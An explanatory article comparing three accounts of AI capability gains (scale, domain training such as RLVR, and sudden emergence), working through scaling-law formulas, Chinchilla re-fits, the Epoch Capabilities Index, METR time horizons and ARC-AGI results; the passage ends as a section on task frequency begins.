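# Scale, domain training or sudden change: competing explanations of capability gains in AI systems

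## What a capability gain is and how it is measured

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, which it can use to write programs, operate software and work through mathematical problems. A capability is a kind of task that such a model can complete, and a capability gain is an improvement at that task from one model to another, usually a later or larger one. For example, on mock problems for the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023 and its GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Researchers disagree about where such gains come from. Some credit scale, some credit training aimed at particular domains, and others hold that gains arrive in sudden changes. Comparing these explanations requires some understanding of how developers make models and what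 the usual measures can and cannot detect.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the tokens that came next more probable. The developer chooses the mix of text but mostly does not choose what the model learns from it. The model learns about chemistry or Python because that helps it predict the text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the process as training a compressor, which is equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

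Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) lets it apply the knowledge. This division takes a position in the dispute, because if post-training only gives the model access to what it already knows, much of the credit for a gain belongs to pretraining.

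Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the kind of post-training that matters most here. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No human has to mark the work, so developers can do this in enormous volume, but only where they can write a checker. The method suits mathematics and code well, but not fiction. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, points out in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that it is hard to write a program that verifies that a story is good. Models with a lot of this training usually write out long working before they answer, and are called reasoning models.

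### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scale covers three quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training data comes in tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For pretraining, a common approximation links them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter requires per token: about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and doubling both quantities quadruples the compute.

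Better methods can substitute for scale but are distinct from it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the FLOP, researchers say it has doubled effective compute. A model's effective compute can therefore rise substantially while its training FLOP stay the same.

### Cross-entropy loss

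The most direct measure of pretraining is how well the base model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take the sentence that Raschka uses as an illustration, "I really like chocolate", with invented probabilities. After "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1. After "I really", it gives "like" 0.5, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 2.303, 0.693 and 3.912. They add up to 6.908, and a third of that is a loss of 2.303. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which here is 10: on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. "Log-perplexity", "pretraining loss" and "cross-entropy loss" are names for the same number, and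 lower is better.

If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss falls to 2.07. The improvement comes entirely from one word, but the average would be the same if every word had become slightly easier to predict. Loss therefore doesn't show which abilities have improved. It also depends on the text used. OpenAI's published figures, for example, measure prediction of the company's own code. Loss on held-out text describes the base model, so it doesn't capture anything RLVR adds later. Raschka notes that log-perplexity doesn't measure success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance.

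### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. Accuracy is easy to understand, but benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI puts the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation at one to three years. A test also reveals little when it is far too hard or too easy for a model. GPT-4 scored 1% on the AIME problems and 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so neither test could have shown much difference between it and a slightly better model. The usable range of scores can also be narrower than 0 to 100%, since guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Finally, developers can use RLVR to train models on any task that a program can grade, as METR (2026) observes in a note on the limits of its own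 measurements, and a high score may then overstate what the model can do outside the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, where most models had taken only some of the tests. They borrowed from item response theory, the statistics of examinations, in which one equation covers both the candidate and the question:

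P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the expected score, θ the model's capability, b the benchmark's difficulty, and a its slope, which is high when the tasks are about equally hard. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same constant to every θ and b would change no prediction, so the researchers fix the scale by setting b = 0 and a = 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns.

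On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has θ = 1.60, so its expected WinoGrande score is σ(1.60) = 1/(1 + 0.202), or 83%. GPT-5 has θ = 2.65 and an expected score of 93%, ten points higher. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with b = 2.5 and a = 4, the same increase in θ would raise the score from 3% to 65%. For its published index, Epoch AI rescales θ so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

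The real scores show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and GPT-5 score about 132, 140 and 150 on the index, so the two steps between them are nearly equal. On the mock AIME problems, the first step raises the score by 61 percentage points and the second by 14. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of math problems, the steps raise it by 9 and 16 points.

Benchmark scores cannot establish that equal steps on the ECI are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But if φ = e^θ and β = e^b, the formula becomes P = φᵃ/(φᵃ + βᵃ), which predicts exactly the same scores as the original for every model on every benchmark. Capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale become 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the φ scale, so the second step is nearly three times the first instead of equal to it. No benchmark result can favour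 one version over the other. The equal spacing comes from the curve that the researchers chose, and a straight line on the ECI is compatible with an underlying ability that grows steadily or ever faster. Stretching the scale in this way does not change the order of the models. It also preserves a sharp kink in a trend, provided that the kink did not come from a change in the mix of benchmarks.

A single number also doesn't show how performance differs between kinds of task, which is a problem when the question is whether gains are general. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. The opposite error seems just as likely, because a gain in mathematics and code will look like a gain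 in everything if those two make up much of the index.

### The METR time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human time, a unit that is easy to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In Rein's examples, picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings takes about eight hours.

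The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, starts with skilled people doing the tasks against the clock. METR averages their successful times, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. A model with α = 3.5 and β = 0.5 has a horizon of 2⁷ minutes, a little over two hours. The best models in the 2025 paper had horizons near 110 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

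People often misread a model's time horizon as how long it can work unattended. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a manager can hand over two-hour jobs. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Individual estimates are also imprecise. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic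 error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Equal steps in time horizon also may not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the ECI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same history can therefore look like steady progress on the index and exponential growth in hours.

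### Three accounts and three senses of "sudden"

According to the scale account, models improve mainly because developers train them with more compute, parameters and data, and the improvement spreads across most kinds of task. On this view, other techniques mostly bring out abilities that models have already gained from this process. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that these techniques are "mostly harnessing" it.

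On the domain account, the largest recent gains come from training on particular kinds of task, above all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and code. If this is right, ability should rise most on the kinds of task developers targeted and much less on others.

According to the sudden-change explanation, some abilities stay near zero as scale or training increases, then appear over a narrow range because part of how the model works has reorganised. If so, tests below that range give little warning of what models can do above it.

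Scale and domain training are causes of capability gains, while suddenness describes the shape of the curve when scores are plotted. That shape depends on what the horizontal axis shows. If it shows the steps of one training run, researchers test saved copies of a single model as training proceeds, and a sudden gain appears as a score that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. If it shows size, each point is a separate, finished model, ideally built by the same recipe with more and more compute. Researchers call an ability emergent if the smaller models lack it and the larger ones have it. Calling a steep rise of either kind a phase transition in the physicist's sense is a further and stronger claim.

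Capability can also be plotted against calendar time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's base models by date and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier break, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, on three of four measures. A break in the trend over time need not involve a jump in either of the other senses. A company that suddenly buys ten times as much hardware will produce a break even if all its models lie on a single smooth curve of ability against compute. And an ability that appears suddenly in the middle of a training run may not produce a break in the trend over time, because the public sees only the finished model.

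The three explanations can easily overlap, as an invented example shows. A laboratory trains four models on the same mix of data, with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and tests them on reading old lute tablature. They score 1%, 1%, 2% and 70%. On forty other tests, the largest model beats the next largest by only a point or two. Scale caused the gain, since nothing else changed, but the gain is also confined to one domain and sudden across model sizes. Now imagine that the laboratory had deliberately included thousands of pages of tablature in the data, and that the largest model scores only 2% when retrained without them. The smallest model was trained on the same pages and still scored 1%. The gain required both the compute and the pages, so neither alone explains it.

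The explanations conflict only when each makes a claim about a particular comparison. The scale explanation might claim that, with the data mix fixed, more compute raises nearly every score by a predictable amount. The lute result counts against this. The domain training explanation might claim that, with compute fixed, the extra pages raise the tablature score and nothing else. The retrained model supports the claim about the tablature score, but the laboratory would have to rerun the forty other tests to check whether nothing else rose. The sudden change explanation might claim that no measurement on the three smaller models could have predicted the 70%. That could be false even though the jump in the scores is real, if the probability those models gave to the right notes had been rising all along.

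## The case that gains come from scale

The case for scale begins with an unusually regular relationship between the size of a training run and the loss at the end of it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the design of the network. With the number of parameters held constant, they could change the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and barely affect the loss. Parameters, tokens and compute mattered far more, and the loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were plentiful:

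L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is compute in petaflop/s-days (1 petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The formula holds only if the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must eventually do so, since loss cannot reach zero. The large constants depend on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more, and they are small.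 With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

The same experiments gave the first evidence that the gains are broad. The researchers trained the models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then also tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. Loss on these other sources was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell as loss on the Reddit-linked pages fell.

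### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues also used their laws to recommend how to spend a larger compute budget, but their advice turned out to be wrong. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget.

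Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, whatever its length. A loss measured partway through a run, before the rate has come down, is higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop at that point. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how data and model size should grow together. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

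Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that has a separate term for each source of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a letter could end with "regards" or "best wishes". The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

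DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla make a good worked example because they used about the same amount of training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last two columns use the constants from a later re-fit.

| | Gopher, 2022 fit | Chinchilla, 2022 fit | Gopher, re-fit | Chinchilla, re-fit |
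|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's main weakness was too little training data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss slightly, but its extra data lowered it by much more. Chinchilla also averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. It beat a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

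The re-fit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which researchers at Epoch AI partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants did not fit it well. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow for the number of models trained. The new values are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best division of compute in three ways, and the formula disagreed with the other two methods. For Gopher's budget, it favoured a model of 40 billion parameters, with about 60 training tokens per parameter. The re-fitted constants resolve this disagreement, giving about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, very close to the Chinchilla model that the team built.

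The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that readers could interpret the original paper's parameter counts in several ways, differing by up to 15%, but that the choice hardly changed the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, but adds that this is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

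The exact form of the curve is less settled. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for size and data, whereas the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues lets them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with that interaction. It compares the new formula with Chinchilla's on one collection of training runs. When both were fitted to the full set, the Chinchilla formula's error was two to three times as large for larger models or for more data, but the two had similar errors far outside the fitted range. When both were fitted to a more limited selection, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside that range was about six times as large. There is therefore much stronger evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale than there is for any particular forecast of how low it will go.

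### Why each further improvement costs more

If a developer divides compute optimally, the two penalties in the Chinchilla formula shrink together, in proportion to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). The re-fitted constants give γ = 0.178. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.156 above the ideal loss, E. Lowering it by 0.03 would take about 3.3 times the compute. A second reduction of 0.03 would multiply the compute by a further 4.6, a third by 8 and a fourth by 30. Together, the four reductions would take more than 3,500 times the compute, and a fifth would bring the loss almost to E.

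This bears more on how long gains can last than on where they come from, so it may be a less serious weakness in the scale account than it looks. It also doesn't establish how much a reduction of 0.03 matters. If the last few hundredths make the difference between a model that writes plausible proofs and one that writes correct proofs, the increasing resources needed to achieve them might be justified.

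### Why better prediction should bring ability

None of these formulas includes a term for ability. Supporters of the scale account link loss to ability by arguing that predicting text well requires the skills used to write it.

The argument is often put in terms of compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a program can use a model's predictions to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the loss is the average storage space per token in different units. The 2022 fit gives 2.88 bits per token for Gopher and 2.79 for Chinchilla. To save more space, a model has to find more regularities in the text, and some of these come from arithmetic, law or what people know about one another.

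Suppose a training text contains "347 × 28 =". A model that can only guess the rough size of the answer might give the correct continuation, 9,716, a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9. A model that can multiply would have almost no loss. Training therefore favours changes that let the model multiply, though nobody set out to teach it multiplication.

In the same example, if a sum of this kind turns up once in every 100,000 tokens, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only 0.00007. About 800 skills of that value would add up to the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla in the 2022 fit. Common patterns such as spelling and grammar lower the loss much more, and a model can learn them early. What remains to be learned should increasingly be rare or difficult. This may be why small improvements in pretraining loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what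 a model does, as Weights & Biases reports from the team that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

A defender of scale might add that a lower loss is only limited evidence of new skills, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising names and dates, or by improving very slightly on every word. A base model may also have a skill and not use it. Asked to continue a weak student's essay, a good predictor will produce more weak writing, since that is what probably comes next. Supporters of scale therefore see post-training as the step needed to make the model use its best abilities.

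Pachocki extends the argument to the whole field. He thinks modern AI techniques mostly draw on what the compressor has learned, though he writes that from afar the field can look like older software, with different techniques for different capabilities. He therefore proposes loss as a common measure for developers and for shared safety standards.

Readers can use OpenAI's chart of its base models to match each generation's abilities to a level of loss. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) puts the loss of GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 between 0.902 and 0.904, and that of GPT-4.5 at 0.876. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) places GPT-5.5 near GPT-4.5 and describes GPT-6.2 as a huge leap beyond GPT-5.2. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because they were measured on different text, OpenAI's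 own code, so the two sets are not comparable.

Matching abilities to losses in this way is easy only in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The compression argument is a reason to expect more ability as loss falls, but not a way to predict which ability comes next.

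### Models of different sizes at the same loss

If a model's ability depends only on its loss, a small model trained on a lot of text should be as capable as a large model trained on less, provided both reach the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by comparing models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with equal loss performed similarly on various tasks. Model size and the amount of training data seemed to affect ability only through their effect on loss.

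This is probably the best direct evidence for the loss version of the scale account, but the researchers kept the body of text, the tokenizer and the architecture the same. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Changing the mix of text could distort the comparison even more. Two models could have the same average loss even though one predicts code well and poetry badly and the other does the reverse, and there would be no reason to expect them to score equally on a programming test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that model size and quantity of data are interchangeable routes to ability, but it doesn't test what happens when developers change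 the kind of data.

Du and colleagues also found that on certain tasks ability appeared only once the loss had fallen below a particular threshold. This held with both all-or-nothing and continuous measures, and they concluded that extrapolating from models whose loss was still above the threshold could not predict the ability. Gains could therefore come from scale even if not every ability improves gradually, because scale could lower the loss smoothly while some abilities appear abruptly.

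### Three versions of the claim

People who attribute capability gains to scale may mean that ability depends on raw compute, on effective compute or on loss. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily count against the others.

Raw compute, the simplest scale explanation, does not fully explain capability gains. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute but differed clearly in ability. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more post-training into a smaller model, which Epoch AI attributed to competition leaving too little time to do the same with a larger one. Epoch AI did not expect the drop in training compute to continue with GPT-6. Both examples are consistent with the narrower claim that more compute brings more ability when the developer keeps the method the same.

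Effective compute expresses the gain from a better method as the amount of extra hardware that would produce the same gain. For example, under the re-fitted formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute, so Chinchilla's better split of compute between parameters and data was worth a factor of nearly seven. With the original constants, the factor would be infinite, because the penalty for limited data would by itself keep a model trained on 300 billion tokens above Chinchilla's loss, however many parameters it had. An efficiency gain is always relative to some older method and some target, and estimates of it can be very sensitive to the fitted curve.

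In the loss version, it doesn't matter how a developer lowered the loss. More chips, a better algorithm and cleaner data count only to the extent that they improve prediction. This version is the closest to Pachocki's, and one advantage is that developers can measure loss before they know how the model does on any benchmark.

The claim that effective compute explains a gain can easily become one that no result could refute. Suppose a laboratory gives a model a new kind of reinforcement learning and its mathematics score rises from 40% to 70%. An analyst calculates that reaching 70% with the old method would have taken 20 times the compute, and concludes that effective compute rose twentyfold. If the analyst then says that effective compute explains the higher score, the explanation is circular, because the twentyfold figure was calculated from the score. The analyst could have used the same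 calculation to "explain" a gain from better tools, a lucky choice of examples, or training on the test questions.

The claim becomes testable again if the analyst has to use the efficiency gain measured on one task or metric to predict results on another. For example, the analyst could estimate the gain from loss on unseen text and use it to predict benchmark scores, or estimate it in mathematics and use it to predict results in history and translation. If the new training is equivalent to 20 times as much compute in mathematics but gives no gain in translation, no single amount of extra compute describes it, and the domain account describes the result better. For the same reason, an improvement in method should not count as "scale".

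### What each version predicts

With the method fixed, more compute should lower the loss along a smooth curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and most abilities should improve as the loss falls. The prediction about loss has held up well for years. It would count against the scale explanation if larger models from the same recipe stopped following the curve, or if their loss kept falling but their abilities did not improve. Whether individual scores rise smoothly depends on how ability changes with loss, and scale can cause a sudden gain, as in the lute example. Predicting benchmark scores is therefore a harder test than predicting loss.

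If gains come from scale, an increase in effective compute should raise scores on most kinds of task, as more hardware would. This prediction fits well with a general factor, a single score that accounts for most of the differences between models on many benchmarks. The scale explanation would be weaker if efficiency gains, measured in advance, consistently raised scores only on the tasks the developer had targeted. One or two small exceptions would not matter much.

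The loss version is the boldest because it implies that models with equal loss should have equal ability, which has already proved false for finished products. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

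Supporters can fall back on base models, where the evidence from Du and colleagues still holds, and argue that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there. That argument also needs a test, because without one it could explain any gain, just as effective compute can. A laboratory could apply the same kind and amount of reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses. If pretraining sets the limit, the models with lower loss should stay ahead on tasks both inside and outside that training, and further reinforcement learning should stop helping a weaker model before it catches up. If the weaker model did catch up across a broad range of tasks, it would be hard to maintain that the later methods were mostly using what the base model had learned in pretraining.

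## The case that gains come from training for particular domains

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, separates skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. This depends less on its final score than on how much it knew at the start, how much it practised and how different the new tasks are from that practice. If two programs both solve 90% of a set of puzzles, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

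Enough practice can produce skill without this kind of intelligence because it leaves the model so little to work out. If each puzzle combines two rules from a list of 50, there are 1,225 possible pairs, and a developer can train a model on all of them. With six rules per puzzle there are nearly 16 million combinations, which is still manageable if a program generates the puzzles. A model could learn every combination separately, score almost 100%, and still fail on a puzzle that used a 51st rule.

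According to the domain account, something similar has happened in mathematics and programming. RLVR has given models so much practice in these domains that their scores can rise whether or not they get better at learning anything else. Supporters of this account can accept that models do more than memorise, as long as performance declines as tasks become less like those used in training.

Supporters of scale can reply that scale also makes learning more efficient. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss. A model trained in enough domains may also encounter few unfamiliar tasks, in which case the distinction would matter less in practice than in theory.

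### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet built ARC-AGI so that practice would help as little as possible. A puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and people find most of the puzzles easy.

ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models did badly on them for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 18% later that year, and then o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining is an unlikely explanation for the jump. Training on the puzzles is a more obvious one, but o3 had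 also had a lot of other reinforcement learning, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

A very small model can get a respectable score on the original ARC test by training only on puzzles, without broad ability. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a model trained from scratch on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card, with no English text. It scored 44% on a public set of puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 9%, but only 7% on the second version of the test. Vakde treats the result as progress in learning from little data, since there are only about a thousand puzzles to learn from.

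ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of ARC-AGI, remained difficult for less than two years. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report on that contest, warned of a new kind of contamination, "knowledge-dependent overfitting". Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

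ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small games that come without instructions. An agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Early scores were low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the kind that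 preserves reasoning. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to explain by domain training. The scored games are not public, so GPT-6 Astra could not have trained on them, yet in one configuration it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system, built on a general-purpose open model, that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. However, one of the selected submissions used weights from reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design, inference and training choices.

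Defenders of the domain account can still reasonably reply that a developer could build thousands of games like the 25 demonstration games ARC Prize has published. Action efficiency counts the moves a model makes in a new game but not its earlier practice, while Chollet's definition counts both. A model that had played a million invented grid games could therefore score as a fast learner on the test even if it was slow to learn overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole series, that it may measure aptitude for a class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The scores alone can't show whether domain training explains the gains, because that depends on what the developers trained on.

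Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 need just as much care to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the original harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising long records instead of cutting them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. The lower score was therefore at least partly due to the information the harness discarded, rather than a lack of general ability. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they were not made for the test and every customer can use them.

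### Common tasks and common answers

Practice also matters in pretraining, even though the developer may never have considered the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a model trained to predict Internet text should do best on tasks that are common there and on answers that look like ordinary text. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where frequency should not matter.

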